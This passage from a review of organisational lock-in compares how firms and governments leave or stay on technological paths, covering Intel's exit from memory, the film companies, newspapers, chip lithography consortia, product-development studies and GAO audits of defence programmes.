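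Intel's argument over whether to leave the memory business ended in the middle of 1985. Andy Grove asked Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said a newcomer would get out of memory. Grove asked why the two of them shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves (FAB's *From memory to microprocessors* prints the exchange). Intel told its staff about the decision on 10 October 1985. By 1992 it was the largest semiconductor maker in the world.

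Sydow and colleagues recommend bringing in a perspective from outside the path, and Grove did this by imagining one. But by then Intel had already moved most of its capacity. The exercise mainly brought the official strategy into line with what the factories were already doing, so that Intel could also move its research engineers.

Intel's exit from memory was easier than most. Rumelt points out in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that microprocessors were already profitable and growing. They needed the same factories and many of the same skills as memory, and leaving memory meant giving up 2 or 3% of a market in which Intel was losing money. The decision is very different for a firm that holds almost all of a market that is still profitable, as Polaroid did in instant film after forcing Kodak out.

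Lécuyer adds that choosing the right product was not enough. Intel seemed close to bankruptcy in 1985 and 1986, and its recovery also depended on reforming its factories, which adopted Japanese equipment and methods and then copied one standard set-up exactly from plant to plant. This complicates the case for flexible development. In the 1970s Intel had deliberately developed new manufacturing processes on the production line, rather than following the usual order of developing them in a laboratory and then handing them to a factory. This got new chips to market fast, but the factories were unreliable, and standardising them was part of the solution.

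Lécuyer also found that Intel's leaders were slower than most American chip executives to see how far behind their factories were. Until the early 1980s they mostly attributed Japan's success to subsidies, cheap capital and a closed home market, whereas managers at nearby National Semiconductor had recognised the threat by 1977. Intel's top managers therefore had blind spots like those of Polaroid's managers, but a rule at Intel kept resources moving while they were wrong.

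### Intel's second path

Success with microprocessors led Intel into a new lock-in. *Strategy as Vector and the Inertia of Co-evolutionary Lock-in* (Burgelman, 2002) follows Grove's years as chief executive, from 1987 to 1998. Before then, projects inside Intel had competed for resources, and top managers often endorsed the winners afterwards. Grove set strategy at the top instead and focused the company almost entirely on chips for personal computers.

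The strategy was extremely profitable and reinforced itself. Faster chips sold more computers, software makers wrote programs that needed the faster chips, and the profits paid for the next generation. Burgelman calls the result "co-evolutionary lock-in", meaning that the company and its market had shaped each other so closely that Intel's decisions became tied to its existing product. Four attempts to build new businesses inside the company showed the resulting inertia. Burgelman's later article, *Strategic Consequences of Co-evolutionary Lock-In*, analyses this by distinguishing "induced" projects, which fit the official strategy, from "autonomous" ones, which people start outside it. The exit from memory had relied on the autonomous process, which Grove's strategy left little room for.

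Grove knew the danger in principle. In the 1996 paper, Burgelman and Grove advised top managers to encourage dissent, move resources towards whatever is thriving, and make anyone who wants to forgo profit for "strategic reasons" prove the case. Intel could still correct a mistake quickly when it did not affect the company's main business. When customers protested about a small flaw in its Pentium chip in late 1994, Intel first refused to replace the chips but agreed within weeks to replace them all.

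Arthur's payoff table shows a weakness in the advice to follow profit. A rule that favours the best current margin will choose a new option only once that option already earns a higher margin, as microprocessors did by 1983. Chips for mobile phones, which sold for far less than chips for personal computers, would probably have failed the same test for years, and Intel never won a large share of the phone market. The rule that took Intel out of memory chips could therefore have helped to keep it in personal computers even if Grove had changed nothing.

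### Newspapers and the internet

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspapers, summarised in AcaWiki's *Unbundling the structure of inertia*, divides inertia into resource rigidity, a failure to change what the organisation spends money on, and routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses that money. Polaroid had little resource rigidity, since it spent a great deal on digital research, but a lot of routine rigidity.

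Gilbert found that a firm can become more willing to invest in a new technology while becoming less willing to change how it works. When newspaper managers saw the internet as a threat, they found money for it, but the sense of threat also made them hold more tightly to familiar ways of working, so they spent the money on reproducing the newspaper on a screen. *Reporting on Business*, from Nieman Reports, describes a survey that indicates how common this was. In autumn 2000, 54% of the managers of 100 leading newspaper websites called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat. About half of the 100 largest newspapers took more than 75% of their online content straight from the printed paper.

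Gilbert recommended using the threat to raise money and then giving that money to a separate unit. According to Managing Research Library's *Organizational inertia*, separation made parent companies less inclined to impose their authority and let the unit's managers run local experiments that the newspaper's usual business model would have ruled out. People from outside the company widened the range of ideas the unit considered. People in the unit saw the internet as an opportunity because they had no printed paper to lose.

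Later research supports Gilbert's remedy, separate units, better than his explanation. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and colleagues repeated the study with German book retailers and European mobile phone companies, and ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises the results. They found that "threat or opportunity" mixes up whether managers expect a loss or a gain with how much control they think they have. Managers who expected a loss released money only when they felt moderately in control. Contrary to Gilbert's account, managers who expected a gain could also release money if they felt in control. Separate units still helped, because their staff developed their own identity and felt free to experiment.

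These studies look at how well a firm adapts to a new technology, but adapting well does not ensure survival. A newspaper could build a lively, original website and still lose the classified advertisements that had paid for its reporters.

### Rival chip makers prepare a successor together

Chip makers print circuits onto silicon by shining light through a patterned mask, a method called optical lithography. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. From the mid-1970s, people in the industry predicted that the method would soon reach its physical limit and proposed replacing light with X-rays, electrons or ions, but chip makers were still using optical lithography after every predicted end date had passed.

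Sydow, Windeler and colleagues (2012), in *Organizing R&D Consortia for Path Creation and Extension*, began with what looked like a clear case of lock-in. Drawing on 96 interviews collected since 2003 and on documents from Europe, Japan and the United States, they found that the semiconductor industry was deliberately extending its existing chip-making method while also developing a possible successor. Until the 1980s, large firms such as IBM had managed such changes on their own. By the time of the study, competitors did much of the work together in research consortia such as SEMATECH and IMEC. One consortium, EUV LLC, worked on extreme ultraviolet light, which has a far shorter wavelength than the light then in use.

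This is parallel development with the cost shared among firms. In the two-design example, when each design costs either 80 or 100, testing the second one is worth only 5, so a single firm would not pay 10 for the prototype. If three firms need the same machine and split the price, each pays about 3.3 and the test is worthwhile. For the same reason, chip makers could afford to keep developing a successor for decades while the old method was still improving.

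When the study appeared, it was unclear whether the industry would ever leave conventional optical lithography. Chip makers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light at the end of the 2010s, but they still print many layers of each chip with the older light. In the railway, keyboard, reactor and car histories, no industry led itself from a common standard to a better one with few users. The chip makers came close to doing this, though partly by keeping the old standard in use.

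Sydow and colleagues use the case of optical lithography to argue that people can deliberately shape a technological path together, which moves them some way towards the idea of path creation. On this reading, optical lithography lasted so long because people who had alternatives in view worked hard to extend it. But the industry had unusual advantages. Everyone agreed that the technology would reach a limit and that only one successor would win. The firms competed over chips and could safely cooperate on the machines that make them. Extreme ultraviolet lithography also replaced just one step in production, so chip makers could adopt it without giving up their customers or their source of profit. The change created a new dependence, because one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines.

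### A camera maker that stayed and then left

CameraCorp, a research pseudonym for a small German camera maker, is useful for comparing exits because it both stayed on its path and left it. The firm became famous for its 35 mm film cameras in the 1920s. All four mechanisms affected it. Departments coordinated around optical and mechanical excellence, customers built up collections of lenses that fitted only its cameras, engineers became more skilled in glass and precision mechanics, and staff assumed that customers wanted nothing else.

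In 1994 the firm set up a separate digital group near a university. The group produced working prototypes and a few products, but the rest of the company would not adopt its methods. By the mid-2000s the firm was nearly bankrupt. In 2004 a new investor bought into it, later took a majority stake, and tackled the mechanisms that kept it on its old path one by one. Electronics engineers now joined projects from the start, and the firm moved money from lenses to digital imaging. Its first digital model used a sensor smaller than a frame of 35 mm film, although the company had always rejected smaller sensors because they spoiled the match with customers' lenses. The change involved many setbacks, but the firm won a place in the digital market, partly by selling its cameras as luxury goods.

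### What the exits had in common

Accounts of these firms suggest four things that might help an organisation leave a path: an internal rule that lets alternatives grow, an outside view, a separate unit, and a way to share the cost.

| Case | Rule that let an alternative grow | Outside view | Separate unit | Shared cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid | No | Chief executive from another industry, 1995 | A research group that senior managers could overrule | No | Bankrupt, 2001 |
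| Kodak | None known | Chief executive from another industry, 1993 | Yes, from the 1980s | No | Bankrupt, 2012 |
| CameraCorp | No | New investor, 2004 | Yes, from 1994 | No | Stayed for ten years, then left |
| Newspapers | No | Yes, in some units | Yes, in some firms | No | More experiments online |
| Intel | Yes | Imagined by its own managers | No | No | Left memory, 1985 |
| Chip makers | No | Not needed | Research consortia | Yes | New method in use |

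Separate units do worst in this comparison. Kodak and CameraCorp both had them, but neither benefited until something else changed. Intel had none, and it left the memory business quickly, partly because its memory chips and microprocessors shared a factory. The newspapers show that a separate unit can try things the parent would forbid, but having one does not make the parent adopt the results.

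Hiring a chief executive from outside did not save Kodak, which hired from Motorola in 1993, or Polaroid, which hired from the toolmaker Black & Decker in 1995. One reason an outside investor was able to save CameraCorp may be that the investor owned the firm and could tolerate losses, while a hired chief executive answers to shareholders used to film profits. Another is that CameraCorp was small enough to survive on a narrow luxury market, which would not have sustained a company of Kodak's size.

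Intel's rule would not have saved the film companies. Under it, Polaroid in 1993 would have put every spare dollar into film, which had the highest margin, because digital imaging was losing money. Sharing research costs through a consortium would not have helped them much either, since Polaroid had already paid for the research and had the camera.

The firms that left a path differed from those that failed more clearly in what they could move to than in how they tried to change. Intel had microprocessors, which were already more profitable. The chip makers had a successor technology that served the same customers, and the southern railways of 1886 changed to a gauge the rest of the network already used. The film companies had no alternative that earned as much as film. An organisation that still has time to change would do better to ask what it could move to, and how much that would earn,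 than to copy another firm's structure.

### Cases told after the event

These comparisons are suggestive at best. The table has only six rows, while four present-or-absent features can combine in 16 ways, so many explanations will fit it equally well. Other researchers would add more features. *Unpacking the Disruption Process* (Cozzolino, 2018) lists several reasons scholars have given for established firms' slowness, including dependence on existing customers and uncertainty about demand. Both explain Polaroid's slowness as well as beliefs do.

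People also judge these decisions by their outcomes. Because Polaroid failed, its managers' faith in film looks like blindness. If they had sold printers and ink at a profit, business schools might now teach that faith as discipline. Intel's exit from memory chips looks wise because microprocessors boomed, yet Micron, another American company, stayed in memory through the same price war and still makes the chips. Leaving was a good decision for Intel, but the case does not show that staying would have been fatal.

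Interviews have a similar problem, since people remember having doubted whatever went wrong. Vinokurova partly guarded against this by using documents from the time, which led to a very different picture of Kodak from the usual one. Burgelman had unusually close access to Intel because he had worked with Grove on research since 1989 and taught a course with him since 1992. That access is probably why we know about the wafer rule, but it may also have led him to present the strategy as more central, and the factories as less central, than Lécuyer does.

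A few cases can refute a general claim. Kodak's alone shows that separate units and heavy spending on a new technology are not enough. Cases can also reveal a mechanism that nobody would have thought to include in a model, such as a rule for allocating capacity that changes a company's strategy before its leaders do. They cannot show how often such a rule works, because a promising product that was denied capacity while its margin was still low seldom leaves enough of a record for anyone to write a case about it.

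## Field studies comparing development processes

A study of one firm cannot show how that firm would have done with a different development process. Several researchers have therefore compared dozens or hundreds of projects to see which finished sooner or produced better products. Few of them asked whether organisations got stuck with early choices, so most of their evidence on lock-in is indirect.

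### Computers and internet software

*Accelerating Adaptive Processes* (Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, 1995) uses data from 72 projects at computer firms around the world to compare two explanations of how firms develop products quickly. In the "compression" explanation, a firm knows the steps in advance and saves time by squeezing them together. In the "experiential" explanation, the firm does not know the steps in advance and saves time by trying designs and correcting them.

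Eisenhardt and Tabrizi reported that projects moved faster when they had several design iterations, extensive testing, frequent milestones, a powerful leader and a team drawn from several departments. Involving suppliers, designing on computers and overlapping the steps were associated with speed only in mature parts of the industry. Neither planning nor rewarding people for keeping to the schedule made projects faster. The milestone result is awkward for critics of gates, since milestones and gates are similar. Frequent milestones may help because they limit how long a team can work from a wrong assumption. However, the study measured speed, and a computer developed quickly may still sell poorly.

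Software writers had recommended iterative methods for years, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *Product-Development Practices That Work* noted that the most widely quoted evidence came from a few successful projects. In *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001) collected data on 29 completed projects at 17 firms, including the projects that produced the Netscape and Microsoft web browsers. Fourteen professional reviewers of such products scored each one against its competitors at launch, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning equal quality. They scored the products again after seeing the average scores.

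Project managers estimated that, on average, their teams had built 41% of the final product's functions when customers first saw a prototype, 61% when the team first joined the modules into a working system, and 77% when customers got a test version, or beta. One project released its beta at 34%.

Projects that got customers' reactions earlier made better products. After an adjustment for size, the timing of this feedback alone explained more than a third of the variation in quality. A project that got feedback one standard deviation earlier than average scored about 0.3 points higher, where product scores ranged from 3.5 to 5.5. Joining the modules early explained only about 15% of the variation. MacCormack and colleagues think firms understood the software well enough but did not know what customers wanted. Scherer had seen something similar in weapon programmes, where doubts about feasibility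 fell early but doubts about usefulness lasted.

Teams that put more effort into architecture, the division of a product into modules, also did better. A manager at the search company AltaVista explained that its designers kept modules independent, so that changing one would not disturb the others, and accepted a less efficient product in return. In the two-design example, this trade-off would lower the switching cost, *S*. It may suit an organisation that cannot afford a second prototype.

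One firm gave the researchers a project it considered successful and another it considered poorly executed. Reviewers scored the second higher, and the first had also used more resources relative to its complexity. The first project had kept to a carefully optimised design that customers no longer much wanted by the time of the launch, while the second had continually changed its specification as rivals released new features. The senior manager had evidently judged both by how closely they followed a plan. If many managers do the same, a linear process will look successful inside a firm whatever customers think of the product, which gives the firm a reason to use it again. The process would then reinforce itself, but one pair of projects is weak evidence for this.

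The measure of early feedback is also flawed, because MacCormack and colleagues calculated how much of the product was in the beta as a percentage of what it contained at launch. Suppose two teams each release a beta with 60 features, and one then adds 20 more while the other adds 60. The beta contains 75% of the first team's product and 50% of the second's, so the second team seems to have asked customers earlier, although both asked at the same point. Reviewers probably also prefer the product with more features, so part of the result may reflect able teams that could add a lot at the end. The adjustments for code size and staff time reduce this problem but do not remove it.

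### Gates that are too strict or too lenient

According to Bergmann and Smolnik in *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, the best-known system of gates is Stage-Gate, which Robert Cooper introduced in the late 1980s. Its gates are supposed to stop a bad project before it becomes expensive.

Sethi and Iqbal (2008), in *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, surveyed 120 projects that used Stage-Gate. Projects became less flexible when reviewers repeatedly applied strict, objective criteria. Inflexible projects learned less, especially where the firm's technology was changing fast, and novel products then did worse in the market. Softening the gates by letting projects through conditionally, as some firms do, did not help.

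All 120 projects had gates, so the survey compares strict gates with looser ones and cannot show what projects without gates would have done. It also leaves out the main benefit of a strict gate, which is that reviewers stop bad ideas, because market performance can only be measured for products that reach the market.

Gates can also fail to stop projects, as *Stage-Gate Escalation* describes at the former phone maker Sony Ericsson. At the early gates, nobody had the information to prove a business case wrong. The information became easier to get later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing and did not update the business case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the attention this attracted seemed to make cancellation less likely. Data from a second company showed the same pattern. Klein's argument for early testing assumes that an organisation will act on what it learns,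 which Sony Ericsson often did not do.

*Anatomy of a decision trap in complex new product development projects* (Van Oorschot and three colleagues, 2013) examines a project whose managers missed warnings for more than a year. TechCo, a semiconductor company, spent 85 weeks and €20 million developing a chip for car entertainment systems before cancelling the project. *The Boiled Frog Syndrome in Project Management* (Van Oorschot, 2014) traces the trouble to a small but constant shortage of staff, which delayed one stage after another. Managers repeatedly extended the current stage by taking time from later ones, so the project's spare time seemed safe. They didn't realise it had gone until week 53.

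For example, a hypothetical project has five stages, each planned to take 20 weeks but actually taking 24 with the staff available. After the first stage, managers cut the plan for the other four to 19 weeks each and still promise to deliver in week 100. After the third, they have 28 weeks left for two stages, so they plan 14 weeks for each and keep the same delivery date. The project will actually take 120 weeks, which anyone could have worked out after the first stage by assuming that the others would also take 24.

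The team was experienced, but most meetings brought both good and bad news, and the team concluded that the project was late without being in serious trouble. It also discussed the schedule and budget more than the missing staff. Van Oorschot recommends that managers track how delays add up, not only changes since the last meeting. A project this short of people would have been late under any process, but the division into stages made it easy for managers to hide the delay. The case is closer to escalation of commitment than to path dependence, because the work went badly from early on.

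Venture capital firms invest in young companies in rounds and can refuse to fund the next one. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examined American venture investments between 1989 and 2004 and found that firms became less likely to stop as they took part in more rounds, although expected returns fell from round to round. Guler points to politics inside the firms and to pressure from co-investors and the funds' own backers. Safeguards against one person's bias can make stopping even harder by involving more people with something to lose.

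Staw's experiment could not test whether commitment grows with each round, but Guler's data suggest that it does among professionals with their own money at stake. If each round adds partners who then press for the next one, the process reinforces itself within a single investment. Some decisions to continue may still have been sensible, because a declining return can be better than the alternatives.

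The remedies for lenient and strict gates seem to conflict. *Rational versus intuitive gatekeeping* (2018) reports a randomised experiment in which researchers influenced the thinking style of experienced practitioners before they made gate decisions. It recommends training reviewers to think rationally and giving them more rules and templates, which is close to what Sethi and Iqbal found harmful to novel products. One solution may be to have strict rules about what a team must have learned by each gate and looser rules about what the product must look like.

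### Toyota's sets of designs

Toyota is the usual example of a firm that keeps several designs open. Ward, Sobek and colleagues described its method, "set-based concurrent engineering", in *The Second Toyota Paradox* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Designers consider a set of alternatives, narrow it gradually, explore many prototypes and give suppliers only partial information. *The Second Toyota Paradox* credits this seemingly cumbersome method with better cars, developed faster and more cheaply.

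Suppose the suspension team can work with a space 60 to 80 centimetres long and the body team can offer 70 to 90. Both teams can then continue working within the shared range of 70 to 80. If the body team had instead fixed the length at 85, the suspension team would have started work on something that could not fit. According to *Toyota's Principles of Set-Based Concurrent Engineering*, a follow-up by the same research group in MIT Sloan Management Review, Toyota may take longer to define its solutions but then moves faster towards production.

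The method seems to lower both costs of waiting in the two-design formula. An alternative that exists only as a range of dimensions costs far less than a finished prototype, so *t* is small. Toyota's suppliers also start work before they know the final design, perhaps because they expect Toyota's business whichever design it chooses. If so, Toyota gives up little by not committing early, and *e* is small too. A company that changes suppliers with every product could not count on its suppliers to start early.

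According to the follow-up article, many readers doubted that Toyota really worked this way. It is hard to tell how much of Toyota's success comes from the method. The researchers found it at Toyota but not at other Japanese or American carmakers, so they effectively had a sample of one, and Toyota differs from its rivals in many other ways. MIT Sloan Management Review also describes fast development as the main advantage of Japan's car industry, so the other Japanese firms were presumably fast without the method.

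### Is most of a product's cost fixed early?

Advocates of careful early design often say that 70 or 80% of a product's cost is fixed at the start. Cluett's *Life cycle costing-design to cost concepts* gives a typical version for equipment, in which the concept phase decides about 70% of the cost of ownership, engineering and construction decide another 20%, and owners can influence only the last 10%. If this were right, early choices would bind an organisation tightly under any process.

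In *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, Ulrich and Pearson (1993) looked for the origin of a claim they had used many times. A widely used textbook took its figure of 70% from a 1988 magazine article, which took it from an internal study at Ford. A Ford employee told them the study was "just an informal survey" and not something to rely on. Another reference led to Rolls-Royce, where engineers had examined 2,000 drawings of parts and found that 80% of the opportunities to cut costs required a change of design. That figure is a share of the possible savings rather than of the cost.

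The claim is also unclear. There is no limit to how wastefully a factory can make something, so there is no maximum cost to take 80% of. If an electrical component must contain a certain amount of gold, its design fixes most of the cost, even though the designer has no choice about the gold.

Ulrich and Pearson compared how much manufacturing cost varies with a product's design and with the factory that makes it. They took apart 18 coffee makers that all made equally good coffee and estimated what each would cost to make in six hypothetical factories, one well run and one badly run in each of a low-cost, a medium-cost and a high-cost country. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive designs in the same factory (the design range) was slightly smaller than the gap between the cheapest and most expensive factories for the same design (the manufacturing range).

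The table gives their estimates for the most expensive design, a Krups, starting from a badly run factory in a high-cost country. "Redesign" means matching one of the cheapest designs, a Rowenta.

| What the firm changes | Cost per coffee maker |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $14.54 |
| Moves to a low-cost country | $9.73 |
| Redesigns | $9.72 |
| Moves and runs the factory well | $8.06 |
| Redesigns and runs the factory well | $6.98 |
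| All three | $4.98 |

Redesigning the product saves as much as moving the factory abroad, so design matters a great deal. But a firm could still cut the cost by 45% without changing the design, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that design had already fixed 80% of it. The published version, *Assessing the Importance of Design Through Product Archaeology* (Ulrich and Pearson, 1998), reports that if the coffee-maker designs were all made in the same hypothetical factory, their costs would differ by about half the average cost. The most plausible reason was that some firms are better at product development than others. All these figures are estimates, and they leave out most factory overheads and any radically different way of making coffee.

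In *Design determines 70% of cost*, Barton, Love and Taylor (2001) also dispute the claim. They argue that decisions form chains, so the cost of a design depends on what the rest of the business does later. In experiments with a simulated company, they found a benefit from designing for the business as it is and will be, instead of an idealised one. In *Is a focus on collaborative product development warranted*, Labro (2006) searched the literature and found only anecdotal evidence for the 80% rule, but could not tell whether the rule was false or nobody had tested it properly.

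A more recent study, *A Comparison of Design Decisions Made Early and Late in Development* (Tan, Otto and Wood, 2017), appears to confirm this. It traced 58 defects in two drone programmes at an aerospace firm to the decisions that caused them. The multiplier in the table measures the extra work that resulted from a faulty activity.

| Phase | Activities | Share with a faulty decision | Rework multiplier | Share of expected cost |
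|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the concept was frozen | 17 | 59% | 13.0 | 33.5% |
| From then until the design was frozen | 75 | 28% | 7.4 | 52.7% |
| From then until production | 27 | 22% | 2.9 | 10.1% |
| Production | 16 | 0% | 1.0 | 3.7% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that decisions before the design freeze account for 86% of the cost, which supports the rule. But their total includes planned work as well as rework, and 68% of all activities took place before the freeze. The concept phase, which is what most people mean by "early", accounts for only a third.

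The study's figures for when the firm discovered its mistakes are more useful. Compared with concept-phase mistakes that engineers found immediately, those found during detailed design took about 3 times as much rework, and those found after the design freeze took about 15 times as much. Many of these mistakes were requirements that contradicted each other, such as a payload too heavy for the chosen range. The firm left nine of the 58 defects unfixed because of the expense. This is good evidence that the rework needed for a change rises steeply over the course of a gated process, but it does not show that one programme's choices made the same choices more attractive in the next.

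### Gates and agile methods

Cooper defends gates by arguing that the method has changed. Cooper (2008) describes versions in which stages overlap, teams run some gates themselves, and firms remove steps that add nothing. Cooper and Zhao (2026) go further in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, writing that many companies still use decision systems built for a slower world and that the aim should now be "maximizing learning velocity". This is close to what critics such as Sethi and Iqbal wanted.

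Companies had been adapting gates for some time. In *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 engineering managers in the car industry, 48.6% said their companies used the traditional process. Firms that modified it did so for efficiency, and their products were not significantly less novel. *Best Practices in the Idea‐to‐Launch* compares the top performers among 211 businesses with the rest and links certain practices to success. One of its two sponsors, the Product Development Institute, promotes Stage-Gate, and the article acknowledges a lack of hard evidence about which form of governance works best. Such a comparison also cannot show whether the practices caused the success or whether success gave firms the money to adopt them.

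Agile methods are a form of iterative development in which a team works in cycles of a few weeks and shows the result to users after each. They conflict with gates less than they appear to, because a sponsor uses a gate to decide whether to keep paying, while a team uses a cycle to decide what to build next. A company can run agile cycles between gates, as long as the sponsor does not demand a complete specification at an early gate and then judge the team by it. That kind of judgement can reward projects like MacCormack and colleagues' "successful" one.

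Teams may also need skill to benefit from the freedom to change a product. *Between flexibility and discipline in new product development* (2018) compares two teams that developed award-winning products with two that failed, all in the same setting. One flexible team with the necessary expertise redefined its product halfway through and succeeded, and the researchers treat expertise as a condition for flexibility to work. The sample is very small, but the finding agrees with the result of the card game at the Italian festival, where inexpert players did better if they kept to a routine.

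### Firms choose a process to fit the project

The largest problem with these comparisons is that managers do not choose a process at random. PMI's research on product development identifies uncertainty as a key reason for managing a project adaptively, and uncertainty also makes failure more likely. Suppose 80% of routine projects and 40% of novel ones succeed under any process. If firms use strict gates for 80 of 100 routine projects and 20 of 100 novel ones, and iterate on the rest, then 72% of the gated projects succeed and 48% of the iterative ones do, although the process made no difference.

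If firms usually save iteration for their hardest projects, studies that find a benefit from it over gated development may understate that benefit. But if the most talented teams are the first to try new methods, or the only ones whose managers trust them with so much freedom, the studies overstate it. MacCormack and colleagues found that the type of product and the proportion of new code had no significant effect on how a team worked, which makes it less likely that the nature of the project explains their result. They could not check for team talent in the same way, apart from counting how many earlier projects the members had completed.

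Their results also come from an industry in which a new version costs little to distribute, and they thought the same practices would probably explain less in stable markets. Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's finding that compressing the steps worked in mature computer segments supports this. Neither study includes a product as expensive to change as a ship.

Researchers could learn more by assigning development processes at random, as Dow and colleagues did with web advertisements. Random assignment would be cheap for a company that runs hundreds of small software projects a year, but not for a government that buys one class of frigate every few decades.

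## Project records and audits of large public programmes

Governments keep records of their large purchases, and auditors read them while the programmes are still running. Audits avoid a weakness of case studies of firms, because auditors examine expensive programmes whether or not they make a good story. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the US Defense Department's most expensive weapon programmes, on which the department plans to spend over $2.4 trillion. It excludes classified programmes.

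### Commitments that come before the evidence

GAO's name for the department's usual method is linear acquisition. Oakley (2025), in *Defense Acquisition Reform*, explained it to Congress. Officials fix a programme's cost, schedule and performance before design begins and before anyone has tested the critical technologies. (Shelby Oakley directs GAO's work on weapon buying.)

Budgeting also pushes officials to commit early. The department has to secure long-range funding before it understands a programme's business case, which is GAO's term for the balance of technology, design knowledge, money and time needed to meet a military need. Officials may lose the money to another programme if they do not spend it quickly, so they award a large development contract as early as they can, often arguing that the shipyards or factories need the work. GAO wrote in June 2026 that officials too often measure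 success by money spent instead of capability delivered.

Reviewers at the early gates of these programmes see plans and promises instead of test results. When the estimates turn out to be wrong, the department generally buys fewer weapons, drops features or accepts a deficient product years late, which GAO calls "failing slow".

Major programmes expect to take just over 12 years on average to reach a first usable capability, and the 43 that have done so took an average of 11. The true average is probably longer than 12 years, because that figure excludes programmes the department cancelled and six that have not set a new date, most of them after long delays.

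### Four programmes that ended badly

| Programme | Purpose | Time and money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Visual Augmentation System | Augmented-reality headsets for soldiers | 7 years, about $1.8 billion | Nearly 10,000 headsets go into storage |
| Next Generation Operational Control System (OCX) | Software to control the GPS satellites | Over 13 years, more than $7 billion | The Space Force cancelled it in April 2026 |
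| Constellation frigate | Small warship | Over 5 years, $3.4 billion in contract options for six ships | The Navy cut its plan from 20 ships to two, and may stop those |
| M-10 Booker | Armoured vehicle | Over 7 years | The Army cancelled it |

The Army bought the headsets too early, producing two versions with little evidence from realistic tests. Soldiers complained about the first version in operational testing, and the Army skipped that test for the second. The headsets added weight to the helmet, worked badly in low light and performed no better than existing equipment. But the Army was not locked in. It kept its old equipment, dropped a third version before production, moved the contract from Microsoft to Anduril and started a new programme. Because the design was not modular, the Army cannot reuse the parts, so having bought 10,000 headsets gives it no added reason to choose a similar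 one next time.

GAO gave the headset programme its top rating for collecting user feedback from the start, but criticised it for not acting on that feedback. OCX received a similar mix of praise and criticism. Collecting feedback keeps a choice open only if the designers can still change the design.

OCX, the new GPS control system, comes closest to lock-in. The programme worked to fixed requirements throughout, and its officials told GAO that defining a minimum viable product so late would be going backwards. In July 2025 the Space Force accepted the software with several waivers, and testing it with the rest of the GPS system then exposed extensive problems. That autumn the Space Force compared finishing OCX with upgrading the old control system and concluded that finishing OCX carried much more schedule risk. Nobody knows whether the same comparison five years earlier would have given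 the same answer. But OCX had been in trouble for much of its life, so by Schreyögg and Sydow's distinction it looks more like escalation of commitment than path dependence.

The frigate's troubles look mostly like bad management. The Navy chose an Italian design already at sea, expecting to change it only a little, but its own requirements forced large changes. By July 2025 the ship was over 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated, which would probably have reduced its speed and range. That September, three years after construction began, the functional design was only 87% complete. To save weight, the Navy and the shipbuilder considered removing back-up systems and cutting firefighting capacity. After years of holding to its requirements, the Navy was considering which ones to give up while the first hulls were under construction.

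GAO calls the cut a predictable result of the Navy's strategy, while the Navy attributes it to a strategic shift. Officials plan to spend $2 billion on other work and training for the frigate's builder, which shows that the Navy depends on its shipyards. A different company will build the next frigate, using a Coast Guard ship's hull unchanged. Officials say they have matched the requirements to a narrower mission this time. The Booker was the easiest programme to cancel, as officials put its contract termination costs at only $65 million.

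A self-reinforcing mechanism is easier to find in the old equipment that these programmes were supposed to replace. When a new tanker aircraft is late, the Air Force has to spend money keeping 40- or 50-year-old tankers flying, which leaves less money to fix the problems that delayed the new one. The same may apply to GPS. During each year of delay, operators kept using the old control system and engineers kept maintaining it, which would make upgrading it look better next to an unfinished replacement. GAO calls the general pattern a vicious cycle and gives examples, but does not estimate how often it happens. Even so, it is the kind of feedback that the strict definition requires.

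### Decisions that come before the official decision

GAO dates a programme from its formal start, but a sponsor may have committed itself well before. Cantarelli and colleagues (2010) examined two Dutch railways in *Lock-in and its influence on the project performance of large-scale transportation infrastructure projects*. The Betuweroute, a freight line from Rotterdam to the German border, and the High Speed Line South, which runs from Amsterdam towards Belgium, both cost far more than planned.

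Cantarelli and colleagues looked for four signs of lock-in: sunk costs, a need to justify earlier decisions, escalating commitment, and inflexibility with the closing off of alternatives. They found them both before and after the formal decision to build. In their view, the real decision came much earlier, when the estimates were much lower. As an invented example, suppose politicians in effect commit to a rail line at an estimate of €2 billion, parliament approves it at €3.5 billion, and it costs €4.5 billion. The overrun is 29% from the formal decision but 125% from the real one. An auditor who starts from the formal decision will miss most of the overrun, and a review gate at that point comes too late to stop the project.

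Cantarelli and colleagues define lock-in as escalating commitment to an ineffective course of action, so their evidence is more directly about escalation than about increasing returns. A reinforcing mechanism is still plausible in such projects, because each agreement with a town along the route gives another party a reason to oppose any change. But two expensive projects cannot show how often early commitment leads to overruns, because a line that politicians settled on early and then built to budget would have attracted less attention.

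### Slow planning and fast building

Bent Flyvbjerg, who took part in the Dutch study, argues that sponsors should plan slowly and build fast. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on records of more than 16,000 projects, of which only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Planning is cheap, so mistakes cost little to correct at that stage. Once construction starts, every extra month exposes the project to price rises, elections and accidents.

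By planning, Flyvbjerg means repeated design and testing, so his argument for it is not a defence of linear development. The film studio Pixar, for example, makes a rough video of a whole film from drawings and its employees' voices, shows it to an audience and then revises it. It usually does this about eight times before starting the expensive animation. Flyvbjerg favours a fixed design, but only after many revisions.

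The Sydney Opera House is the book's main cautionary example. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, was in poor health and wanted the work to get far enough that no successor could stop it. Construction began in 1959, before the engineers knew how to build the roof. Cahill's deliberate lock-in worked, and the building opened in 1973 at more than fourteen times its first budget. With an honest estimate, it might never have been built, which some people would count in favour of the early start.

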